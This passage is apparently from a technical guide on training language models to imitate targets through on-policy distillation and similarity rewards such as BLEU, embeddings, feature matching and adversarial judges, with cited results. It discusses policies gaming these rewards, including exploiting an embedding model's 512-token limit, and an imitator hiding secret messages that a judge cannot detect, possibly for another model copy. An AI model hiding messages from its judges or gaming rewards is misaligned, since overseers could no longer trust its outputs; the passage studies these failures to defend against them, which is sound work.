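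Adhinarta and colleagues didn't test SDFT, and their results may reflect how little information the reference solutions gave the teacher. On the mathematics rollout they examined, adding the solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities. Before any training, it is therefore worth checking how much a demonstration changes the model's probabilities on its own attempts, because if they barely change, there is nothing to distil.

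A demonstration can also help the teacher too much. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation reduced performance in mathematics by up to 40%. A teacher that can see the solution expresses less doubt, and the student learns to do the same. But on new problems, where no solution is available, the student needs to notice and correct its own errors. Self-distillation for reasoning is therefore best tested on unseen problems.

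### A separate teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation replaces the copy with a separate and usually stronger teacher. Thinking Machines implement it as a small change to RL:

1. The student writes an attempt and records the log-probability of each token.
2. The teacher reads the attempt once and computes its own log-probability for each of those tokens.
3. Each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
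4. An RL update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

The negative of this advantage, averaged over the student's choices, is the reverse KL at that position, so the update lowers that KL. The update credits each token only with its own advantage, not with those of later tokens. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show that this gives a biased but much less noisy estimate of the gradient for whole texts. In the worst case, its variance grows with the square of the text's length instead of the fourth power.

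Thinking Machines illustrate the scoring with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student solves it as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin this wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it. An outcome reward would have given every token the same penalty.

In the main experiment, SFT on solutions to 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The experiment then compared how many additional floating-point operations different methods needed to reach about 70%.

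| Next step | AIME 2024 | Student computation | Teacher computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on about 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation used about one-ninth as much compute as SFT if the teacher's solutions for SFT already existed, and about one-thirtieth if the teacher still had to generate them. Both ratios depend on an extrapolated SFT result. Thinking Machines estimate that RL to 68% would take about as much compute as the larger SFT run. They also cite the Qwen team's figures, in which RL took a model from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% from the same starting score in 1,800.

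For a closer comparison with RL, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL and used the result to teach the original model. The student matched its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer updates than RL had taken, and with 50 to 100 times less computation. But RL had already found the strategy that the student copied, so the comparison shows how little computation a student needs to copy a good teacher and leaves out the computation needed to produce that teacher.

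On-policy distillation can also repair damage caused by SFT. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then used the original model as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Company questions | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The mixed version after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

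The model regained most of its ability to follow instructions and kept its new knowledge. SFT had to come first, because the original model couldn't have produced the facts in its own attempts.

### Stronger teachers that don't help

A student may learn nothing from a higher-scoring teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two mathematics teachers for the student R1-Distill-1.5B. One was JustRL-1.5B, which is the same student after further RL, and the other was R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same family with slightly higher scores. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL-1.5B when trained with it, but didn't improve with the larger model as its teacher.

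Li and colleagues then started from JustRL-1.5B and used the two R1-Distill models as teachers. Training with either teacher lowered its performance to about the pre-RL level, even though the 7-billion-parameter teacher scored higher than JustRL-1.5B. They conclude that a teacher needs capabilities that the student's training hasn't already covered, and that a larger model with the same training may not have them.

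The teacher's way of reasoning also has to be close enough to the student's. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned more from a 4-billion-parameter base model trained with GRPO than from the standard Qwen3-4B, although the two teachers had similar scores. To narrow this gap, Li and colleagues first ran SFT on the student with 200,000 responses from the standard Qwen3-4B. On-policy distillation then worked better throughout training and reached a higher final score. Using prompts from the teacher's own training also helped, but it made the student's output less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other prompts.

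### Learning signals that vanish

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tracked the distillation loss for seven pairs of students and teachers over 200 updates. By the end, the loss had fallen by an average of 96.2% when the teacher was the student itself after RL, but by only 25.1% when the teacher was a larger model. The table instead gives the largest reduction during each run.

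| Student and task | Teacher | Loss reduction | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Itself after RL | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | Itself after RL | 96.3% | 12.0 | 71% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | Skywork-7B | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 16% |
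| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B after RL | 65.1% | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14% |

In the runs Zhao and colleagues examined with larger teachers, a measure of the gradient's strength fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. They don't know why. Their proof that a student can approach a teacher whose parameters are close enough to its own fits the successful runs but doesn't explain the others.

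They have no tested fix. They tried SFT on the teacher's responses before distillation, which had helped Li and colleagues, but it didn't help in either of the two teacher-student pairs they tested. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, the final score was 40.2% with SFT first and 42.7% without. The results may differ because Li and colleagues started from a base model, while these students had already learned to reason or follow instructions.

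The closest teachers here existed only because someone had already run RL successfully on the student, which limits the usefulness of the obvious advice to choose a teacher close to the student. Training can still help in practice when the loss stalls. The largest gain in the table, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher that had been through RL, even though the student closed less than half of the gap.

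### Preferred tokens that the student never writes

Like other RL objectives, reverse KL pushes only weakly on improbable tokens, because it scales the push on each token by the student's probability for it. In the sea example, the teacher gives "iron" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.01. The push on "iron" is about 0.05 under reverse KL and 0.59 under forward KL. If the student's probability were 0.0001, the reverse KL push would fall to about 0.001, while the forward KL push would stay near 0.6.

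*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in real training runs. One student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ended its responses with a different special token from its teacher, Qwen3-8B. Training suppressed the student's end token, but the student almost never sampled the teacher's, so the teacher's token stayed improbable. The student could no longer end its responses and began to repeat itself. Masking the end tokens or using the same one for both models removed the problem.

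Training on mismatched tokens also disturbs the model's predictions elsewhere in the text, because all positions share the same parameters. When Zhang and colleagues updated the model on a single position, the sampled token's probability almost always moved in the direction indicated by its advantage. In ordinary training on many positions, it did so only about half the time.

One proposed fix uses forward KL at positions where the student gives too little probability to the tokens the teacher prefers, and the usual on-policy update elsewhere. Across three sizes of Qwen3 student, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 points in programming. Each training step took 2.5% to 6.8% longer. Using forward KL at every position did no better.

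### Scores on text the teacher would never write

A teacher's score for a token depends on all the text before it. Once the student starts repeating a sentence, the teacher also assigns a higher probability to another repetition, which may then score well. Fu and colleagues observed this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher. They also found that most sampled tokens had negative advantages, so the few positive ones, often filler words, had a large influence. Sometimes the two models split the same marker into different tokens, and the student was penalized for correct text.

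The new method compares the student and teacher over the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, instead of only the token the student sampled. It also stops the student from sampling very improbable tokens. On five mathematics benchmarks, the student's average score rose from 28.2% to 36.4% with ordinary on-policy distillation and to 41.7% with the new method, compared with 56.0% for the teacher. Ordinary distillation reached 40.7% when it ignored the mismatched special tokens, so that change is worth trying first.

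Long attempts make the problem worse. Li and colleagues had the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, take over from the student partway through solutions longer than 16,000 tokens. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training worked best with response limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, while limits of 10,000 and 15,000 led to instability late in training. Shortening attempts is therefore a simple fix, unless the task needs long reasoning.

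*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a self-teacher becomes much less able to finish correctly as it reads further into a wrong attempt, even though it has seen the correct solution. Its method trains on all of a successful attempt but only the beginning of a failed one. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) calls the same problem *teacher drift*. Its method checks whether the teacher can still recover before training on its advice, and it beat OPSD on mathematics problems in ten languages with three sizes of Qwen3 model.

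### Access to the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which are available from a model with public weights but not from a service that returns only text. Some of the fixes need more of these probabilities, because they compare the teacher's most likely tokens at each position as well as the token the student chose. If the two models divide text into tokens differently, the trainer also has to match up their tokens.

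Researchers are working on versions without this requirement. Song and Zheng's survey lists one, OmniOPD, and Fu and colleagues cite earlier work with teachers that provide only text. If people wrote the targets, the trainer can use SFT, rewrite the targets, or try SDFT, which takes its probabilities from the student. SDFT works only if the student can learn enough from a demonstration in its prompt. If it can't, the trainer needs another way to score the student's attempts against the target.

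## Choosing how to score similarity to the target

Scoring rollouts against the target uses the same examples that SFT would train on. The policy's rollouts add no information about what the teacher would write, and reducing each comparison to one number discards detail. So it seems that training on the score can't teach the policy anything that training on the examples couldn't.

This objection rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data can't add information about its source. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines the objection in a related setting, where the data are people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. A trainer can use those choices in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. The longer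 route first trains a reward model to predict people's choices, then trains the policy on its own outputs, scored by that model. The paper proves that both routes lead to the same policies under idealised conditions, chiefly that the optimisation is exact and that the reward models and the policies can represent the same reward functions.

In its experiments, however, the longer route did better. The task was to summarise posts with Pythia models, which are small and open. For the longer route, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Both routes used the same loss function and training settings, so only the data differed. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

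| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on people's choices | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Two passes of DPO on people's choices | 52.2% | not reported |
| DPO on the SFT model's ranked summaries | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on people's choices, then on the resulting model's ranked summaries | 59.3% | 59.4% |

### Judging can be easier than writing

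The paper's explanation is a *generation-verification gap*. Many people who couldn't write a good summary can recognise one. If the rule for judging summaries is simpler than the policy for writing them, a reward model can learn the rule from fewer examples. RL then looks for a policy that does well under that rule. This procedure only has to choose among policies that are best for some simple rule, while DPO has to choose among all policies. It helps by assuming that a simple rule describes what the teacher wants, not by creating information.

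Two findings support the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. The paper then removed the difference in difficulty to check whether the longer route lost its advantage. With summaries of only two words, which are about as simple to write as to judge, the longer route raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The other test scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference. To predict that score without seeing the references, the reward model would have needed to memorise them, and a model that had memorised them could write them out. Here the longer route gained nothing (0.352 against 0.354).

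The paper also considers five rival explanations. If extra samples only made optimisation easier, adding more should have helped further, but almost tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%. If reward models were only better at using varied data, the gap should have shrunk when all the training summaries came from one model, but the longer route still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. The paper also argues that samples from the policy can't be valuable in themselves when the labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. It attributes part of the gap to DPO being worse at limiting drift from the reference model. It could not rule out the fifth explanation, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Reward models did predict held-out choices better than DPO did, which the simple-rule account could explain.

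The account has therefore passed some fair tests, but those tests were limited to one kind of task, small models and preference data. It also assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones, which is plausible but hard to establish in general.

The reward model in the ROUGE-L result had to guess the overlap with a reference it never saw, so the result doesn't test rewarding the overlap itself. A program that scores similarity has the target for every training prompt and doesn't have to learn anything from the examples. The objection fails because the score's advantage over copying comes from information outside the examples, like the decision that the tower matters and the speed doesn't. The designer of the score has decided which differences matter, and some scores use an embedding model that has learned about meaning from a great deal of other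 text.

Most of the scores below are highest for an exact copy of the target. They differ in how they rank other outputs, and a policy that can't yet write the target learns from that ranking.

### Word overlap

BLEU is an old and very cheap measure from machine translation. It counts how many of an output's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also appear in a reference text:

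BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that match the reference. The brevity penalty is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output. Without the penalty, a policy could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to match. With several references, a sequence counts if it appears in any of them, and the penalty uses the reference closest in length to the output.

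Suppose the reference is "The court sat in New York City on Monday" and the policy writes one of two sentences. The second column of scores uses both that reference and another, "Judges in New York City met on Monday".

| Output | BLEU, one reference | BLEU, two references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The court sat in Los Angeles on Monday | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Judges met on Monday in New York City | 0.36 | 0.52 |

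With one reference, the sentence with the wrong city and the correct paraphrase get the same BLEU score, because BLEU rewards matching sequences of words without weighting the words by importance. Adding a second reference gives the two sentences different scores because it covers more of the acceptable wordings.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) tested how often BLEU and people prefer the same one of two chatbot answers. On 889 prompts, with five references written by strong models, BLEU agreed with people 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. A reward model with 27 billion parameters did slightly better, at 75.6% according to the paper's introduction or 77.6% according to its results section. BLEU needs good references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, but one from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters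 gave 60.9%, which is worse than picking the longer answer. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, probably because the same expression can be written in many ways.

They then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, with 5,000 prompts and one reference each. The table gives averages over four benchmarks of instruction following. The Llama model had already gone through a round of SFT, because it could barely hold a conversation without it.

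| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many updates as RL | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| RL with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| RL with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

RL with BLEU beat one pass of SFT on both Qwen models. But SFT did better on both when it got the same number of updates, and RL also had to generate eight rollouts for every prompt. These results make a good case for replacing a reward model with BLEU, which takes less compute, but a weak case for replacing SFT with it. The model trained with BLEU also gave more factual answers than the one-pass SFT model on two of three question sets. Two annotators, who also co-wrote the paper, rated its answers at least as good as those from training with the reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

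Chang and colleagues sorted prompts by how closely Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the references before training, then ran RL on 1,000 prompts from different parts of the list. Training on the worst-matching prompts gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for the best-matching ones, which was slightly below the untrained model's score. The reward therefore helped most where the model's outputs were furthest from the target, which fits the argument for using RL on difficult targets. The evidence would be stronger if they had also run SFT on each group.

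A similarity reward doesn't control every feature of the output. After training with BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", which had opened almost none of its earlier answers and appears in under 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues think RL amplified a faint tendency from pretraining. An opening word barely lowers the BLEU score of a long answer, so the reward does little to remove it.

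### Closeness in meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v of the rollout and the target:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

A paraphrase that shares no words with the target can score close to 1, but texts on the same topic also score highly, even if a detail is wrong. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" lie close together in a typical embedding space because both are large American cities and appear in similar sentences. The sentence with the wrong city may therefore score as high as the correct paraphrase, or higher. Wrong dates or numbers and a missing "not" can also go undetected. This score also doesn't help much with the terse lower-case notes from earlier, because a polished paragraph with the same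 content has almost the same meaning.

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, used cosine similarity to the reference answer as the reward on 100,000 instruction-following examples. They tried a small embedding model with 33 million parameters and a large one with 8 billion. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers, after training on the Infinity dataset:

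| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 14.9% | 21.0% | 37.1% |
| RL, small embedding model | 11.2% | 26.3% | 35.9% |
| RL, large embedding model | 10.8% | 30.4% | 42.2% |
| SFT, then RL with the small model | 24.7% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| SFT, then RL with the large model | 30.5% | 31.9% | 46.5% |

RL alone didn't reliably beat SFT on this dataset, but it did on all three models with the other dataset, Tulu. SFT followed by RL beat SFT alone every time. However, those models had more training, and there was no run with longer SFT alone, which had made a large difference in the BLEU experiments. Similarity was a poor guide for Qwen on HumanEval, the programming benchmark, where a program can be very close in meaning to the reference and still not run. After training on Tulu, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.2% with SFT but only 56.7% with RL and the small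 embedding model, the same as before training.

The policy could also exploit the small embedding model, which processes only the first 512 tokens of each text. Rollouts could run to 4,096 tokens, and nothing after the first 512 affected the similarity. Wang and colleagues added a penalty of 1 when a rollout repeated a passage longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference's length. Training was stable even without this penalty.

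In a more recent experiment, the targets really are unfamiliar to the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They began with SFT on 5,000 examples, so that the model could at least produce the right script, and then ran RL with an embedding reward on the rest. For comparison, they ran SFT alone on all the examples. They used CMRC, a Chinese reading test, to measure how much of its earlier ability the model kept.

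| Measure | Translation: SFT on everything | Translation: short SFT, then RL | Headlines: SFT on everything | Headlines: short SFT, then RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap with the reference | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.310 | 0.253 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.828 | 0.716 | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| CMRC average | 41.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| Share of comparisons won, GPT-5.2 as judge | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |

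SFT was clearly better at translation, even on embedding similarity, which RL was rewarding. RL did better on headlines and caused less forgetting of Chinese, though some of that protection may have come from smaller updates, because RL used a learning rate 40 times lower and made one pass over the data instead of three. Imitating the reference worked better when the content was fixed and the wording could vary little, even in a language the model knew poorly. The embedding reward was most useful when the reference was only one of many acceptable answers.

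### The order of reasoning steps

For a long solution, neither shared words nor general closeness in meaning says much about whether the student is following the teacher's method. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* scores each step by string matching. Xu, Pang and colleagues, in *RLKD*, instead compare what the steps are for. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model breaks the teacher's and the student's reasoning into steps, each with a plan, a sub-problem and an answer. Another model then compares them in order:

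1. If the two plans match, the step earns 1 point.
2. If the sub-problems differ, the step's points are halved.
3. If the answers differ, they are halved again.
4. At the first step where the plans don't match, the scoring stops.

The total is the reward. It gives partial credit for a good start, which is useful when the student never reaches the right answer. But if the teacher's solution has six steps, a student that follows every plan and gets every answer wrong earns 3 points out of 6, while one that solves the problem correctly but starts from a different sub-problem earns nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore combine this reward with an outcome reward for the final answer.

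The fairest baseline for the step comparison is GRPO with ordinary rewards on the same 3,200 examples. Both runs started from a Qwen model already distilled from the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over repeated attempts at each question.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the distillation | 52.4% | 50.2% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 52.3% | 49.8% | 93.7% |
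| GRPO with the step comparison | 53.6% | 52.8% | 95.1% |

These gains are small, especially on AIME, which has only 30 questions. The gains were much larger for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been distilled before this training. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 10.3% to 21.0%, and the share of questions it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 43.3% to 70.0%. But Xu and colleagues report no results on these benchmarks for that model trained with the outcome reward alone, so it's unclear how much rewarding resemblance to the teacher contributed.

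They also compared the method with SFT on examples chosen to differ from the test questions. The SFT model got steadily worse over 100 updates while the RL model improved. But 100 updates is only about one pass over the data, and Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long solutions often looks worst at that stage.

### Matching the spread of outputs

All the scores so far push the policy towards whichever output resembles the target most. If a teacher writes one kind of answer 70% of the time and another kind 30% of the time, the policy earns the most by always writing the first kind. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, change the aim from maximising resemblance to matching averages. A frozen copy of the original model turns each text into a vector of features, taken from its internal activations. Training then tries to make the average features of the policy's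 outputs equal to the average features of the targets. For each of n rollouts, this leads to the following reward:

reward = 2 × (rollout's features · target's features) − 2 × (average of rollout's features · each other rollout's features)

The first term rewards closeness to the target and the second penalises closeness to the other rollouts. Suppose answers of the same kind have a product of 1 and answers of different kinds a product of 0. If the policy writes the first kind with probability q, the expected rewards are:

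- First kind: 2 × 0.7 − 2q
- Second kind: 2 × 0.3 − 2(1 − q)

With the first term alone, the rewards would be 1.4 and 0.6, and the policy would stop giving the second kind of answer. With both terms, a policy that gives the first kind 90% of the time gets −0.4 for it and +0.4 for the second, so training reduces that share. The rewards are equal only at q = 0.7, the teacher's proportion.

Jelassi and colleagues sampled continuations of only eight tokens and added the SFT loss to the objective. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming questions, their method matched or beat RL with unit tests on HumanEval, although its reward didn't involve running tests. It also reached a lower cross-entropy on held-out solutions than SFT did, while RL with unit tests raised cross-entropy above its starting level. The gains were similar for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their method improved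 scores on languages other than Python, where SFT lowered them. Because training included the SFT loss, the results don't show what feature matching would do alone.

The guarantee also depends on the features. If they are rich enough, only the teacher's true distribution gives the lowest loss, but if two kinds of text have the same features, the policy can substitute one for the other without increasing the loss. With eight-token samples, a program made of convincing fragments could match well and still not work, though the HumanEval results suggest this wasn't a serious problem.

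### Judges that learn from the demonstrations

A trainer who has no formula for resemblance can use an adversarial judge, which rewards the policy for outputs it mistakes for the teacher's. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016 and tested it on simulated robots. Training alternates between the judge and the policy, so the judge can adapt, unlike a fixed score. If the policy starts earning reward with long, flattering answers, the judge learns in its next round of training that such answers come from the policy.

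The approach suits language models because the judge needs only finished texts, so it works with human teachers and with services that don't reveal token probabilities. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* cites work by Sun and van der Schaar (2024) and Choudhury (2025) in which learning a judge from demonstrations had advantages over learning the policy directly. The paper presents this as another example of the generation-verification gap. However, the judge also marks down successful outputs that don't look like the teacher's, the same flaw that made the block-stacking robot fail.

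In Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, Jessica Taylor compares training an imitator to fool a judge with the other main method, scoring it by the log-probability it gives to the person's actual answer. SFT uses the second method. The two methods have complementary strengths and weaknesses.

Suppose the person always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't. A judge can easily check a completed grid, so the trainer learns that the imitation is bad. Log-probability is harder to interpret, because nobody can tell from a loss of 30 nats alone how much lower a better imitator's loss could be.

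Suppose the person takes photos of cat drawings and the imitator produces similar photos with secret messages hidden in the pixels. If the judge can't detect the messages, it won't penalize the imitator for them. In a language model, the equivalent might be a pattern in word choice that carries information to another copy of the model. Scoring by log-probability discourages hidden messages, because any probability the imitator gives to photos with messages is unavailable for the person's real photos, which have none. An imitator that hides a message in 90% of its photos can give the real ones at most a tenth of the probability they could otherwise have, which lowers its score by at least ln 10, or 2.3 nats, per photo. Hiding a message in 1% of photos lowers the score by only about 0.01 nats, though, so training could take a long time to remove rare messages.

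Taylor points out a further difficulty with log-probability, which is that a system may imitate a person efficiently but have no efficient way to show that it gives the person's answer a high probability. Language models normally avoid this by computing the probability of any text directly, but the problem returns when they reason before they answer. For example, a small model that multiplies twelve-digit numbers by writing out the working might give the right product quite often, but finding its exact probability for that product would require adding up the contributions of every possible working.

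RL can avoid this by having the policy write its own reasoning and rewarding it with the probability it then gives to the reference answer. Suppose the correct product has a 5% probability after one attempt at the reasoning and 0.1% after another. With eight rollouts and an exact-match reward, both attempts would probably score 0, but with the probability reward, the first scores 50 times as high as the second. The policy can therefore learn from a teacher's answers without reasoning, and doesn't have to copy them directly.

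Using log-probability as the reward works best when the answer is short. In a long answer, most of the log-probability reflects the teacher's wording, which was the original problem with SFT. The reward also doesn't distinguish good reasoning from luck, because a correct guess stated confidently in the working gets the same reward as a proper derivation.

### Defences against gaming

Using several references helps with any score that depends on wording, as the court example showed, but the references have to suit the task. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts, using five references at once gave an average of 44.2. Single references gave averages from 34.6 to 42.9, depending on which of five models wrote them. The dataset's original references, about half of them human-written, did slightly better than all five together, at 45.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references, which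 were far longer than typical answers, gave the worst results. A trainer with one excellent reference per prompt may gain little by adding mediocre ones.

A threshold prevents the policy from being rewarded for weak resemblance to the target. In the Tibetan experiment, similarity up to a threshold τ received a reward of 0, and anything above it received (similarity − τ) ÷ (1 − τ). With τ at 0.5, a similarity of 0.6 would receive 0.2 and one of 0.8 would receive 0.6. The benefit comes from the zero-reward region, where the policy gains nothing by being slightly less off-topic. Stretching the range above τ makes no difference when every rollout is above the threshold and there is no other reward, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If no rollout exceeds τ, training stops, so the threshold should be near the similarity the policy already achieves.

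Other defences add a second score that fails in a different way. The Tibetan reward needed one because its embedding model handled several languages, so a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese could match the reference well. Without a check on the script, the policy often wrote such mixtures. Zhang and colleagues therefore used 1.5 × similarity reward + 1 × language check, where the check is 1 for consistent text and 0 for a mixture. Because the scores are added, a mixed output can still beat a consistent one. A mixture with a similarity reward of 0.9 earns 1.35, while consistent text with 0.2 earns 1.3. The check is therefore not quite the hard constraint they describe. Multiplying the two scores would make it one, since every mixture would then score 0.

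Combining scores doesn't always help. BLEU plus a reward model predicted people's choices better than either alone, but in the Tibetan experiment, adding BLEU to the embedding reward and language check lowered the final similarity from 0.716 to 0.618. That comparison favours the embedding reward, which directly rewards similarity, but BLEU did pull the policy towards one particular wording. A second score should cover a known weakness of the first. For factual text, it might check that the names, dates and numbers in the target also appear in the rollout, which would catch the wrong city.

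Another possible check does not use the target. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) give a small model only the response, have it infer the instruction, and measure the word overlap between its guess and the real instruction. An off-topic response leads to a wrong guess. They tested 13 small models on choosing the best of four responses, where chance is 25%. On questions about staying on topic, the method averaged 59.6%, compared with 27.3% for the best way of having the models judge responses directly. In mathematics it scored only 27.2%, so it can detect irrelevant responses but not errors.

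The last defence is to aim for the score that demonstrations get, rather than the highest possible score. The two references about the court have a BLEU score of about 0.36 against each other. Both are correct, so a good answer in fresh words should score about the same, and a policy that reaches 0.9 is probably reciting. If the trainer caps the reward at 0.36, the policy gains nothing by copying more closely once it reaches that score. The sentence with the wrong city also scores 0.36, so a cap reduces copying and the more extreme kinds of gaming but doesn't detect mistakes. Feature matching applies the same idea to a vector of measurements, because its loss is lowest when the policy's averages equal those of the demonstrations.

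### Matching the score to the target

Before any RL, a trainer can sample a few rollouts for each of 50 or so prompts, rank them by hand and see whether the score ranks them the same way. The pairs it gets wrong are a preview of what the policy will learn to exploit. Agreement with people is only a rough guide to how training will turn out, since Chang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34, across five reference models, between BLEU's agreement with people and the trained policy's performance. But a score that prefers the wrong rollouts at the start is unlikely to improve once the policy is optimising against it.

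| What the policy should learn | Score to try first | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short answers that are right or wrong | Exact match, or the probability of the reference answer after the policy's own reasoning | Lucky guesses |
| Helpful answers to general requests | BLEU with good references of normal length | Wrong details in familiar wording |
| A meaning that many wordings can express | Embedding similarity, with checks on language, repetition and key facts | Wrong names and numbers, and text beyond the embedding model's limit |
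| A style or format | Direct checks on the features that define it, or word overlap | Content that gets worse as the style improves |
| A method of reasoning | Comparison of steps, combined with an outcome reward | Low scores for valid alternative methods |
| The teacher's whole range of outputs | Feature matching | Differences that the features don't capture |
| A quality that nobody can put into a formula | A learned judge that keeps training with the policy | Flaws or hidden content that the judge can't detect |

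## Running the training and budgeting for samples

Even a good scoring method is useless if all of a model's attempts get roughly the same score, which tends to happen when a small model writes whole solutions to problems that are much too hard for it. Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL), which Deng and colleagues introduced in October 2025, has the model write one step at a time and compares each step with the expert's. Their main experiment used a small model and 1,000 worked solutions that SFT had failed to teach it.

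### One step at a time

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The data were difficult questions, mostly mathematical, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Training goes like this:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrites each solution as numbered steps with short titles, such as "Isolate x". A program discards any result that doesn't fit the format.
2. A solution with N steps becomes N − 1 prompts. The first prompt contains only the problem, the next adds the expert's first step, and so on.
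3. For each prompt, the model writes eight rollouts. In each one it reasons freely for as long as it likes, then gives only the next step.
4. A program compares that step with the expert's and ignores the reasoning.
5. GRPO turns the eight scores into advantages and updates the model.

A six-step solution gives five prompts and 40 short rollouts. The teacher's wording affects the score only through the step, so the model can reason in its own way.

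The score is a matching ratio:

R = 2M ÷ T

T is the combined length of the two steps, and M is the total length of the blocks they share. Python's standard SequenceMatcher finds the longest shared block, then searches for more matches to the left and right of it. Suppose the expert wrote "2x = 8, so x = 4", which has 16 characters including spaces:

| Model's step | M | T | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
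| 2x = 8, so x = 6 | 15 | 32 | 0.94 |
| 2x = 8, then x = 4 | 14 | 34 | 0.82 |
| x = 4 | 5 | 21 | 0.48 |

The wrong answer gets the highest score, because the ratio counts every character equally. By default, Python's matcher also ignores very common characters when it looks for matches in strings of 200 characters or more, so anyone comparing long steps should set `autojunk=False`.

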